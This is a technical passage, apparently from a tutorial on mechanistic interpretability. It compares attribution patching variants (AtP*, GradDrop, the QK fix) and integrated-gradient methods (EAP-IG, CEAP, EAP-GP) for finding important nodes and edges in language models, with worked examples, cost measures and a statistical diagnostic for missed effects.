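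The third requirement motivates GradDrop and has the weakest theoretical support. If every indirect path goes through exactly one later layer, the changes from dropping each layer in turn must add up to at least the size of the estimated indirect effect. A badly cancelled node then gets a higher score. For paths through more than one later layer, Kramár and colleagues say only that failure is possible but intuitively unlikely.

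GradDrop can miss a node when two later layers each cancel its effect. Suppose a node has a direct effect of 1.0, and two later layers, A and B, each remove whatever remains of the node's contribution to the residual stream. The paths through A alone and B alone each contribute −1.0, and the path through both contributes +1.0 because B also responds to the change that A made. The total is zero, and it stays zero when either layer is dropped because the other still cancels the direct effect. GradDrop therefore gives 0. Dropping both layers together would expose the node, but GradDrop never does that. It also can't expose effects that cancel between two heads in the same later layer, because it drops both heads together.

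Kramár and colleagues rely on experiments in the end. Across their tests, GradDrop either reduced the number of false negatives or left it unchanged.

### Combining GradDrop with the QK fix

AtP\* applies both corrections. For a patched query, let $p'_j - p_j$ be the exact change in each attention weight, as before, and let $g_j^{\ell}$ be the slope of the metric with respect to that weight when we drop layer $\ell$. The score is

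$$\hat{c}_{\text{AtP*}}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big|\sum_j (p'_j - p_j)\,g_j^{\ell}\Big|$$

For a key, the inner sum also runs over all the queries that attend to it. The changes in attention weights don't depend on which layer we drop, so we compute them once and repeat only the backward pass. Neurons, values and head outputs need no softmax correction, so AtP\* is just GradDrop for them.

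A key can suffer from both faults at once. Take the saturated key from the earlier example, whose attention weight falls by 0.987 under the patch. Suppose each unit of weight adds 1.0 to the metric directly, and one later layer takes away 0.9, which the gradient overstates as 1.0. In a 12-layer model, the scores are:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain attribution patching | 0 |
| QK fix alone | 0 |
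| GradDrop alone | 0.006 |
| AtP\* | 0.090 |
| Size of the true effect | 0.099 |

The QK fix computes the change in attention correctly but multiplies it by a slope of zero. GradDrop recovers a slope of 1.0 in one of its 12 estimates, but the attention change it multiplies by that slope is 15 times too small.

### Evidence from MLP neurons

Neurons are a good test of GradDrop because the QK fix doesn't affect them. Kramár and colleagues compared the true and estimated ranks of neurons in Pythia-12B on the Barcelona and Beijing prompts, with and without GradDrop. GradDrop greatly improved the estimated ranks of the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed most badly.

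To check that cancellation caused the false negatives, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio above 1 means the indirect effect opposes the direct one. The most significant false negatives that GradDrop corrected had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, while the median among nodes with any direct effect was 0.77.

The first two ratios fit the explanation well. If the direct and total effects have the same sign, a ratio of 5.35 means that the indirect effect is −4.35 times the total, and overstating it by 23% would reduce the estimate of the total to zero. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of 9% would do the same. The neuron with a ratio of 0 has no direct effect, like every MLP neuron before the last token position, so it needs another explanation. Its indirect paths may cancel one another, but this ratio can't detect that. Three neurons on one prompt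 pair are enough to show that cancellation happens in a real model, but they give little evidence of how common it is.

A later test found almost no benefit. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, ranked the 14,336 neurons in each of three layers of Gemma-2-9B, patched roughly the top 256 per layer, and kept the plain estimates for the rest. They then divided the total error by the total size of the true effects:

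| Task | Error with plain ranking | Error with GradDrop ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 1.292% | 1.286% |
| Completing a fact | 1.725% | 1.721% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% |

GradDrop also took between a third longer and twice as long. But this is weak evidence against using it to find missed nodes, because the measure adds up errors over thousands of neurons, most of which neither method patches. In the main experiments on the same model and tasks, patching the neurons that the plain estimate ranked highest already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so GradDrop had few important neurons left to find.

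### What the score no longer tells us

GradDrop takes absolute values before averaging, so its score doesn't show whether patching a node raises or lowers the metric. Kramár and colleagues accept this because they want to find important nodes, and verification gives the sign of each patched node's effect. Anyone who plans to skip verification should also save the plain signed estimate.

The size of the score is also harder to interpret. Suppose a node's whole effect of 1.0 follows one path through $k$ later layers. Dropping any of those layers removes the effect, so the score is $(L-1-k)/(L-1)$. In a 12-layer model, this gives 1.0 for a direct path, 0.91 for a path through one layer and 0.45 for a path through six. GradDrop therefore gives higher scores to nodes that act directly on the output than to equally important nodes that act through many layers.

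Saving the $L$ separate estimates before averaging avoids some of this loss. In the twelve-layer example, a researcher would see that dropping one particular layer raises the node's estimate from 0 to 1.0, and would know where to look for the opposing effect.

### Why many prompts reduce the benefit

How closely two effects cancel tends to vary from prompt to prompt. Kramár and colleagues average the absolute value of the estimate over prompt pairs, so a node whose effects cancel on a few pairs can still score well because of the others. If a node's true effect is 0.1 on each of ten pairs, and plain attribution patching gives 0 on two and 0.1 on the other eight, the average is 0.08, which hardly changes the node's rank. In their tests, GradDrop helped less on sets of 100 and 120 prompt pairs than on single pairs, and they recommend it mainly for single pairs.

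This reasoning assumes that the errors differ between prompts, but Zhang and colleagues found that they often don't. They measured the errors in the estimates for attention heads in two Qwen models on 50 prompts, then used them to correct the average estimates on 100 new prompts. This cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual completion, which could only happen if the same heads had similar errors each time. On a name-completion task, though, the same procedure raised one model's error by 52%. These errors have many causes besides cancellation. Still, if the gradient overstates a later layer's response on every prompt, a cancelled node's estimated effect will stay near zero however many prompts we average, and GradDrop could help.

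### Why edges don't need it as much

Kramár and colleagues leave GradDrop out of the version of AtP\* they recommend for edges. Scoring edges already separates many of the effects that cancel in a node's total. In the twelve-layer example, the edge from the node to the output scores 1.0 and the edges from the node into the opposing layer add up to −1.0, so the scores reveal both effects without dropping any gradients.

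Cancellation can still hide an edge into a node whose downstream effects offset each other, because the edge's score includes all of those effects. A researcher can detect this by checking the edges out of the node. Using GradDrop for edge scoring would add a lot of compute, especially for edges into queries and keys, and Kramár and colleagues judge that the smaller benefit doesn't justify this.

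## Testing for missed components

Both corrections still use gradients for most of the model, so even a corrected ranking can place an important node thousands of positions too low. The direct way to check is to patch every node and compare the true ranking with the estimated one. Kramár and colleagues did this on models of up to 12 billion parameters. They also devised a statistical test for when patching every node would take too long.

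### The cost of verified recall

Suppose a researcher wants the $K$ nodes with the largest true effects. They compute the estimates, then patch nodes in order of estimated size until all $K$ have turned up. Kramár and colleagues count the compute for both steps in forward passes and call it the cost of verified recall. If $r(k)$ is the estimated rank of the node with the $k$-th largest true effect, the cost on one prompt pair is

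$$C(K) = C_{\text{est}} + \max_{k \le K} r(k)$$

An oracle that already knew the true order would need only $K$ passes.

In Zhang and Wang's GPT-2 example, a head that detects repeated tokens has the seventh-largest true effect on a name-completion task, but plain attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it 27th. Finding the top seven heads on a prompt pair therefore takes at least 27 patches, plus about four passes for the estimates, compared with seven patches for the oracle.

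This head is a false negative for someone who verifies 20 heads, but not for someone who verifies 30. Any single false-negative rate depends on this verification cutoff and on a threshold for how large an effect must be to count as important. It also treats a node just below the verification cutoff the same as one a million places further down, even though the second takes far more compute to find. Kramár and colleagues instead plot $C(K)$ against $K$, so readers can look up the compute required for the number of nodes they need.

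One badly ranked node raises this curve for every larger $K$. Suppose 99 of the top 100 nodes have estimated ranks below 150 and the last is at 50,000. Finding all 100 takes 50,000 patches, but finding 90 takes fewer than 150. A second set of curves therefore shows the number of patches needed for 90% recall. If this number is much lower than the number needed for full recall, only a few badly ranked nodes are raising the full-recall curve.

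To compare methods across many models, they also reduce each curve to one number, the inverse-rank-weighted relative cost:

$$\log C_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}\,\log\frac{C(K)}{K}}{\sum_K \frac{1}{K}}$$

The oracle scores 1. The $1/K$ weights give the top 10 nodes, the next 90 and the next 900 roughly equal influence (their weights sum to 2.9, 2.3 and 2.3).

This number can make GradDrop look worse than it is. In Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, GradDrop adds 36 backward passes, which take about as much compute as 72 forward passes. Even if both rankings were perfect, finding the first node would take the equivalent of about 5 forward passes with plain attribution patching and 77 with GradDrop. For the top 1,000 nodes, the totals would be 1,004 and 1,076, a trivial difference. The curves are more useful for anyone who wants to find many nodes.

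### How the Pythia experiments worked

Kramár and colleagues tested four models from the Pythia family, with 410 million, 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 12 billion parameters. Their attention nodes were each head's query, key, value and output at each token position, and their neuron nodes were single MLP neurons at each position. They report the two kinds separately because they expected typical effect sizes to differ between them. The metric was the negative log probability of the correct next token on the clean prompt.

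| Prompts | Pairs | Nodes in the cost comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Country of Barcelona, patched from Beijing | 1 | Neurons |
| Michael gives a drink to Jessica, patched from a prompt where Ashley gives one to Michael | 1 | Attention |
| Two unrelated passages of ordinary text | 1 | Both |
| Name completion, with every arrangement of six names | 120 | Attention |
| Choosing "a" or "an" before an object | 100 | Neurons |

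The random pair is a useful control because in the first two pairs the corrupted prompt closely matches the clean one. Patching between such similar prompts changes only a few facts and may be unusually easy to approximate. The article task pairs ten objects that take "a" with ten that take "an". Its prompts include a worked example of each article because the smaller models did poorly without these examples.

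The alternatives to attribution patching all used real patches:

- The iterative method patches single nodes in random order. On a set of prompt pairs, it alternates between trying each unverified node on one more pair and fully verifying those that look largest so far.
- Subsampling patches many random sets of nodes. It estimates a node's effect as the average change in the metric when the set includes the node, minus the average when it doesn't.
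- The block method patches fixed groups of nodes, then tests the members of the groups with the largest effects.
- The hierarchical method does the same with groups inside larger groups.

Suppose only one of 1,000 nodes has any effect. With blocks of 20, we need 50 patches to find the right block and up to 20 more to find the node. Splitting into thirds at each level takes at most 21 patches in total. But grouping works this well only if effects roughly add up when we patch nodes together. Two important nodes with opposite effects could make their whole block look unimportant. Subsampling also assumes that effects roughly add up, as does a related method in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), which fits a regression to the results of ablating random sets of components.

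For subsampling, blocks and the hierarchical method, Kramár and colleagues tried several settings and generally kept the one with the lowest relative cost, the same measure they used for the comparison. Attribution patching has no settings to tune, so any bias from this tuning favours the alternatives.

### What they found

Attribution patching still clearly beat every alternative. On single prompt pairs, AtP\* further reduced the compute needed to find all the top nodes, although GradDrop's upfront computation made AtP\* look worse than the QK fix alone on the summary measure. The 90% recall curves show that AtP\* ranked only a small minority of the top nodes far too low. A search for most of the important nodes can therefore stop early, but finding the last few may take much longer.

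Plain attribution patching and AtP\* both did only somewhat worse on the random pair. This is tentative evidence, from one pair, that the method doesn't depend on closely matched prompts.

On the two larger sets of prompts, plain attribution patching still did well, and the QK fix helped with the attention nodes. GradDrop helped less than it did on single pairs.

The choice of metric made little difference on the name tasks, but the direction of patching mattered. When Kramár and colleagues patched clean values into corrupted runs on the 120-pair task, AtP\* matched the true ranking notably less well, and they have no satisfactory explanation. The true effects can differ between the two directions, for example when either of two heads can produce the behaviour alone, but this doesn't explain why the gradient estimates one set less accurately.

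The problem isn't universal, either. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) reports a test on Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, in which each head's corrupted activation was replaced with its clean average. The rankings from plain attribution patching and real patching shared 95% of their top 20 heads, 90% of their top 50 and 91% of their top 150. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.60, which suggests that most of the disagreement was among heads with small effects.

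Small effects matter more when the goal is accurate values for every node. Zhang and colleagues needed 2,416 patches per layer on name completion and 5,664 on factual completion to reduce the total error on Gemma-2-9B's neurons to 1% of the total effect, far more than the 256 that found nearly all of the largest effects. On subject-verb agreement, 32 patches per layer were enough to reach 1%, but reaching 0.5% took 5,472. Verifying nodes in rank order works well for finding the largest effects but is slow for measuring every node, so Zhang and colleagues also use the exact measurements to correct the estimates for unpatched nodes.

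The Pythia experiments didn't include integrated gradients as a baseline, so they can't show whether AtP\* misses fewer nodes than integrated gradients does. Zhang and colleagues provide a limited comparison on Gemma neurons. Applying integrated gradients to the 256 neurons per layer with the largest plain estimates left slightly more error on all three tasks than patching the neurons that GradDrop ranked highest, for example 1.313% against 1.286% on name completion. This is unsurprising because patching gives exact values for the chosen neurons. The comparison covers only neurons, so it doesn't show how the methods compare on saturated queries and keys.

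### Bounding the effects that remain

A researcher who can afford to patch every node doesn't need the estimates. For everyone else, Kramár and colleagues offer a diagnostic that sets an upper limit on the effect of any node the ranking missed:

1. Set aside the nodes that AtP\* ranks highest, which the researcher verifies individually.
2. Patch a random subset of the remaining nodes all at once, including each node with a small probability $p$, and record the change in the metric. Repeat this many times.
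3. For each remaining node, compute $\bar{i}_+$, the average change in the runs that patched it, and $\bar{i}_-$, the average in the runs that didn't. The difference estimates the node's effect.
4. Find the smallest threshold $\theta$ for which the data rule out an effect of $\theta$ or more for every remaining node.

The last step uses Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that their groups vary equally. Most tests start from the hypothesis that there is no effect. This one starts from the hypothesis that the node's effect is at least $\theta$, because that is the claim the researcher hopes to reject. The test statistic is

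$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{i}_+ - \bar{i}_-|}{\text{SE}}, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_+^2}{c_+} + \frac{s_-^2}{c_-}}$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations in the two groups of runs, and $c_+$ and $c_-$ are the numbers of runs. A larger $t$ gives a smaller p-value and stronger evidence against an effect of that size.

Suppose the difference for one node is 0.01 and its standard error is 0.005. In a large sample, rejecting the hypothesis at 99% confidence requires $t$ to be at least 2.33, so the bound is

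$$\theta = 0.01 + 2.33 \times 0.005 \approx 0.022$$

The bound would be 0.016 at 90% confidence and 0.025 at 99.9%. Four times as many runs would halve the standard error, which would lower the 99% bound to 0.016 if the difference stayed at 0.01.

Kramár and colleagues use the largest p-value among the nodes, so the bound for the whole model is the largest of the individual nodes' bounds. This makes the diagnostic conservative when there are many nodes, because a single uncertain node can keep the bound high. Suppose a million nodes all have zero effect and a standard error of 0.005. One of them would probably show a difference of about 0.025 by chance, and the 99% bound would be about 0.036. A high bound therefore doesn't prove that the ranking missed anything. The next step is to patch the node responsible for the bound and measure its effect directly.

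Two details in the published method could mislead implementers. The appendix describes a search for the largest $\theta$ with a small enough p-value, but the p-value falls as $\theta$ rises, so the search should find the smallest. The subsampling pseudocode computes the standard deviation by subtracting the squared mean from the sum of squares, but it should subtract the squared mean times the number of runs. This error makes the standard deviation too large, and so the bound too loose, whenever the mean isn't zero.

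Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic on nodes outside the top 1,024. On a single prompt pair, the bound fell to the size of the largest missed effect reasonably early. On a larger set of prompts with no large missed effect, it kept falling as they added runs. The diagnostic takes especially little compute on larger sets because each run draws one prompt pair at random, whereas verifying 1,024 nodes on all 120 pairs of the name task takes 122,880 forward passes.

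The confidence level is reliable only if the results are roughly normal and not skewed, which Kramár and colleagues found tended to be true. They suggest bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs, as a more reliable but slower option.

Interactions between nodes are harder to deal with. If patching $n$ and $n'$ together changes the metric by $\sigma_{nn'}$ more than the sum of their separate effects, the expected difference for node $n$ is

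$$I(n) + p\sum_{n' \neq n} \sigma_{nn'}$$

Suppose a node's true effect is 0.05, its interactions add up to −4 and $p$ is 0.01. The expected difference is only 0.01. More runs narrow the uncertainty around 0.01, until the diagnostic gives a bound below 0.05 and wrongly excludes the true effect with high confidence. A smaller $p$ reduces the bias, but fewer runs patch each node. With $p$ = 0.01, 10,000 runs patch a given node only about 100 times.

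This formula covers only pairs. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that interactions can also arise in every larger subset, because patches at different points in the model compound through the same nonlinear functions. The additivity assumption is therefore a weakness of the diagnostic, although the paper doesn't measure how much it would shift a bound in Pythia.

A component can also matter only in combination with another. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) builds an artificial system of 64 components in which one pair has an effect only when both change. Neither attribution patching nor patching one component at a time can detect that effect. $I(n)$ is zero for each component in the pair, so even a ranking with perfect verified recall would leave both at the bottom.

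### Which variant to use

Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\* for a single prompt pair. For a larger set of prompts, they recommend the QK fix without GradDrop for attention nodes, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They suggest running the diagnostic afterwards if missing a node would be a serious problem. If neither missed nodes nor false positives matter, it may be reasonable to skip both the diagnostic and verification.

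They are less confident about using gradients for whole layers or groups of layers, where a patch makes a larger change and the response may be less linear. These components are usually few enough to patch directly. If there are too many, for instance because the prompt is long, they suggest the block method for one prompt pair and subsampling for a larger set of pairs.

This advice has the most support when attention nodes and neurons are scored individually, on focused prompts, with the log probability of the next token as the metric. Kramár and colleagues tested only Pythia models and, because finding the true effects took so much compute, only a few sets of prompts. They think the results will probably carry over to other language models but can't rule out different behaviour, particularly in the largest ones. They also didn't measure how common false positives are or whether the top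 nodes match the circuits human researchers have found.

In a few cases, Kramár and colleagues saw a node with a real effect on only one clean prompt, such as a node that responds to a particular name. Its true effect averaged over the whole set is small, so neither a better estimate nor more verification will raise its ranking. To find it, a researcher has to look at the prompt pairs separately.

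## Integrating gradients along a path

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted activations. The QK fix corrects for one known function, the softmax, whereas IG can in principle correct for any smooth function between a node and the metric. But the result depends on what IG interpolates, and its two common versions interpolate different quantities.

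### Completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG to measure how much each part of an input, such as a pixel, contributes to a network's output. They compare the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and draw a straight line between the two. For a network $F$, the score of the $i$-th input is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

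The scores have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the whole change in the output:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If we divide a path into tiny steps and add up slope times movement, we get the difference in output between its two ends. Real code uses a limited number of steps, and we can use completeness to check whether there are enough. If the scores don't add up to the measured change in the output, the path needs more steps.

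Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but a different path or baseline can divide the same sum differently among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats the path and baseline as choices that researchers should report with their scores.

### Moving activations or embeddings

To approximate activation patching, we move only one node's activation along the path. With $f$, $a$ and $\delta$ as in the first-order estimate, the integral is

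$$\delta^\top\!\int_0^1 \nabla f(a + \alpha\delta)\,d\alpha = f(a+\delta) - f(a) = I(n)$$

With enough steps, integrated gradients (IG) gives exactly the true effect of patching a node. This is pointless for a single node, because an ordinary patch gives the same number in one forward pass. IG saves compute only when many nodes share the same gradient calculations, and sharing them changes what the scores mean.

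Nodes in a layer can share a path if they all move together. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) describes a method of this kind that works through the model one sublayer at a time. Completeness then means that the scores sum to the effect of patching the whole group. Suppose the metric is the product of two activations in the same layer, and both move from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone leaves the metric unchanged and patching both raises it by 1, but IG gives each a score of 0.5.

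Hanna and colleagues' own method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), interpolates the input embeddings instead. They blend the embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, run the whole model on each blend, and use the average gradient to score edges. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) call this version EAP-IG-inputs and the one that interpolates activations EAP-IG-activations.

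Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ and $e$ the embeddings of a prompt. The score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ with $m$ steps is

$$\big(z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}\big(e^{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(e^{\text{clean}} - e^{\text{corr}})\big)}{\partial v}$$

where the derivative is with respect to the input of $v$. The last of the $m$ points is the clean prompt itself, so with one step the formula is plain edge attribution patching (EAP). The same $m$ forward and backward passes score every edge in the model.

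On a blended prompt, every node has moved part of the way towards its corrupted value. The gradient for one node is therefore computed with everything else changed too, whereas $I(n)$ keeps everything else clean. So interpolating embeddings generally doesn't converge to single-node activation patching, however many steps we use, while interpolating activations one node at a time does.

### Why internal edges lose the guarantee

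The completeness guarantee of integrated gradients doesn't carry over to internal edges in EAP-IG-inputs. The proof assumes that each input changes at a constant rate along the path. The embeddings do, but an internal activation can change faster on some parts of the path than on others. EAP-IG-inputs multiplies the activation's total change by the average gradient, which gives every part of the path equal weight.

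Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give a small example in which this puts two edges in the wrong order. An input moves from 0 to 3, and two branches add their results to form the output. The activation on branch A behaves like this:

| Part of the path | Movement of the activation | Slope of the output | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
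| 1 to 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

Branch A changes the output by 2/3. Its activation moves by 5/3 in total and the average slope is 2/3, so the IG score is 10/9. Branch B is linear and changes the output by 1, and its IG score is also 1. IG therefore ranks A above B although A has the smaller effect. (The published integrals are three times as large because they leave out a factor of 1/3, but the order is the same.)

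The remedy is to multiply each gradient by the movement in its own step. If $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$ of $K$ and $\mathcal{L}^k$ is the metric there, the score becomes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}^k}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

This quantity, called conductance, gives branch A its correct 2/3. With enough steps, the conductances of any set of edges that the whole computation must pass through add up to the full change in the metric. Wu and colleagues call this method CEAP, and it uses the same gradient calculations as EAP-IG. Because it still moves everything at once along the path, it does not match single-edge patching in general, though it does in cases like this one, where the branches' effects simply add.

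### How many steps a saturated key needs

Suppose that the path moves the attention score of the running example evenly, so that the log-odds go from −5 at the corrupted end to 5 at the clean end. With two steps, EAP-IG's rule takes the slope at log-odds of 0 and 5. These slopes are 0.25 and 0.0066, and their average times 10 is 1.28. With five steps, it takes the slope at −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The table shows the sizes of the estimates for this key and for a far more saturated one:

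| Steps | Log-odds from −5 to 5 | Log-odds from −20 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.066 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1.28 | 5.00 |
| 5 | 0.980 | 0.283 |
| 10 | 0.986 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 0.986 | 1.00 |
| True effect | 0.987 | 1.00 |

Five steps are plenty for the first key but far too few for the second. The steep part of the softmax is only a few units of log-odds wide, so accuracy depends on the distance between points. Points 2 units apart measure it well, but points 8 units apart can miss most of it. The QK fix is accurate for both keys without extra steps.

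Tanyel and Ayvaz use a single gradient from the middle of the path in their first-order estimates of patching effects. This method is exact when the curvature is constant. Here the softmax is steepest in the middle, so the estimate of 2.5 is too high. Averaging the gradients at the two ends gives 0.066, which is too low because the softmax is flat at both ends.

These calculations make EAP-IG-inputs look better than it is, because blending the embeddings evenly doesn't change the attention scores evenly. Even in the first layer, ignoring normalisation, the query and key both change linearly, so their dot product follows a curve. If a one-dimensional query and key both go from 2 to −2, their product goes from 4 down to 0 and back to 4. In later layers, the attention scores also depend on every nonlinear function before them. Five evenly spaced blends may therefore all fall where a particular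 head is saturated. Repeating the calculation with more steps shows whether the attribution scores have converged, but not whether they match $I(n)$.

### Nodes upstream of a saturated head

EAP-IG's main advantage over the QK fix is that it can also correct the estimates for nodes that feed into a saturated query or key. When a blend takes the head out of saturation, the softmax passes a larger gradient back to all the earlier nodes at once.

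Patching the early neuron lowers a saturated key's score by 10. The true effect is −0.987, but the plain estimate is −0.066. If the blends move the head's log-odds evenly from −5 to 5, the average slope over five steps is 0.098, so EAP-IG estimates the effect as −0.980, within 0.007 of the true value.

But the backward pass applies the same slope to every earlier node, so a neuron that lowers the attention score by only 1 gets an attribution of −0.098, about nine times its true effect. If ten such neurons together produce the shift of 10, their attributions divide the joint effect fairly among them. The attributions are a sensible measure of how much each neuron contributes to the difference between the prompts, but not of what patching it alone would do.

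### Where EAP-IG beat a single gradient

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG with five integration steps on six tasks in GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges in their setup. For each task, they built circuits (connected sets of edges) of various sizes from the highest-scoring edges, corrupted all the remaining edges, and measured faithfulness. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit performs the task as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the whole model does on the corrupted prompt.

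| Task | Example prompt | EAP-IG compared with EAP |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | "John gave a bottle of milk to" | Similar; both stuck near 0.6 |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that" | Similar; both above 0.8 |
| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | About 0.1 higher in small circuits |
| Country of a capital | "Tirana, the capital of" | At least 0.2 higher at every size |
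| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | Much higher; EAP failed completely below 1,000 edges |
| Category of an object | "diamonds, and other" | Much higher, with a gap that grew with circuit size |

One false negative can ruin a circuit, as EAP's failure on subject-verb agreement shows. The edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block is essential for this task, but EAP scored it too low. EAP also selected many heads that had no connection back to the input, and pruning them left no edges in the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits.

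EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because that metric's gradient is zero on the clean prompt but not on the other blends. With this metric, EAP-IG found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges on the category task, while EAP's circuit was only half as faithful. Circuits built from real patching scores also did worse than EAP-IG's. Hanna and colleagues warn that EAP-IG may have reached full faithfulness by leaving out heads that hurt the model's performance, which a complete circuit should include.

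In smaller tests on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG was again better wherever the two methods clearly differed. It is still widely used. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, runs it on six model families. In a test there on individual neurons, the circuit found by EAP-IG fully reproduced the behaviour when the rest of the model was patched, compared with 89% for EAP.

A method can find more faithful circuits without scoring edges more accurately. Hanna and colleagues compared both methods' scores with the true effects of patching each edge. EAP-IG's scores correlated better with these effects on every task, with a correlation always above 0.8. But its errors weren't consistently smaller, and any difference in error between the methods was tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the true ranking. EAP-IG's top edges generally overlapped more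 with the true top edges than EAP's did, but only within about the first 50.

These results are compatible because a few edges with large effects dominate an ordinary correlation, while thousands of nearly irrelevant edges dominate a comparison of full rankings. The top 50 edges matter most to a researcher who wants a small, faithful circuit. The evidence is weaker for someone worried about missed edges, because Hanna and colleagues didn't measure how far down the ranking the important ones fell. They also couldn't compare EAP-IG with AtP\*, which appeared at about the same time without public code.

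Their tests give little evidence that a precise integral matters. Three steps gave circuits about as faithful as fifty, although Sundararajan and colleagues recommend 20 to 300 steps for an integral accurate to within 5%. Averaging the clean and corrupted gradients, with no blends, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject-verb agreement. This suggests that few of the edges that determined faithfulness in these tasks were saturated at both ends, as the key in the running example is.

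### How much the circuits change

Méloux and colleagues tested whether repeating an EAP-IG analysis produces the same circuit. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks. For each, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and reran the whole procedure. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

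The average was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The average was higher for newly generated prompts (0.790) and paraphrased prompts (0.799).

The choice of settings mattered at least as much. On the later-year task with the instruction-tuned Llama model, the two forms of EAP-IG found circuits of 16 and 17 edges, each of which disagreed with the full model on 20% of prompts. But Méloux and colleagues also compared each circuit with the median circuit across seven configurations, and found an overlap of 0.571 for EAP-IG-inputs and 0.098 for EAP-IG-activations. Papers that report only "EAP-IG" therefore omit a choice that can change most of the circuit.

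Integrated gradients is only one cause of the variation across prompts. In GPT-2 small, the true effect of an edge, measured by real patching, often varied by about half its average size, and a better estimate can't remove this variation. Plain EAP's estimates varied even more, with a standard deviation that often exceeded the average.

Wu and colleagues found that the circuit also depends partly on the prompt's wording. In GPT-2 small, different sentence templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Pooling prompts from both groups averages two mechanisms, so scoring each template separately first is safer.

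CEAP reduces some of the instability. Wu and colleagues ran it and EAP-IG with 200 steps on four sets of 1,000 prompts per task, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they weren't consistently more faithful. Wu and colleagues point out that testing a circuit requires patching all the other edges, after which the activations no longer follow the path used to compute the scores.

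Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend repeating the analysis with other settings and disclosing any result that depends on a particular setting.

### Letting the model choose the path

EAP-IG can waste steps where the gradient is close to zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, followed one edge on the name-completion task and found such flat regions in the first and last fifths of the straight path. Their method replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model. Starting from the clean activation, it repeats three operations:

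1. Measure the squared difference between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation.
2. Move the activation in the direction that reduces this difference fastest.
3. Calculate the gradient of the metric at the new point.

It then multiplies the average gradient by the total change in the activation, as EAP-IG does.

On GPT-2 small, with 97.5% of the edges left out of the circuit, EAP-GP reached 80.1% faithfulness on name completion, compared with 62.4% for EAP-IG and 56.9% for EAP. On the later-year task, where there was little room to improve, EAP-GP scored 99.8%, EAP-IG 97.6% and EAP 96.3%. EAP-GP took about five times as long as EAP-IG.

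EAP-GP's large gain on name completion doesn't show that it estimates the effects of individual edges more accurately. A near-zero gradient in a flat region is correct, because the metric barely changes there. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that completeness holds for any path, not only a straight one. But completeness requires multiplying each gradient by the movement in its own step, and EAP-GP multiplies each one by the total movement. In the running example, taking slopes only at log-odds of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 would avoid the flat regions but give an estimate of 1.71, when the true effect is 0.987.

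The published formula also gives every step a length of 1, so adding steps lengthens the path instead of dividing it more finely, and the path need not end at the corrupted activation. This may help explain why using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. Zhang, Dong and colleagues suggest other causes, including unstable gradients near the corrupted end.

### Integrating through the softmax alone

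If the softmax is the main problem, we can integrate through it alone. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) does this in ACC++, a method for finding which earlier components make a head attend strongly to a particular token.

The residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so each attention score is also a sum of contributions. ACC++ splits every component's output into the separate directions that the head's queries or keys can read, and treats each piece as a signal. Let $C_{ij}$ be the amount that signal $i$ adds to the score of token $j$. The path scales all the scores together from zero, where attention is uniform, to their actual values. For attention to token $s$, the signal's score is

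$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt$$

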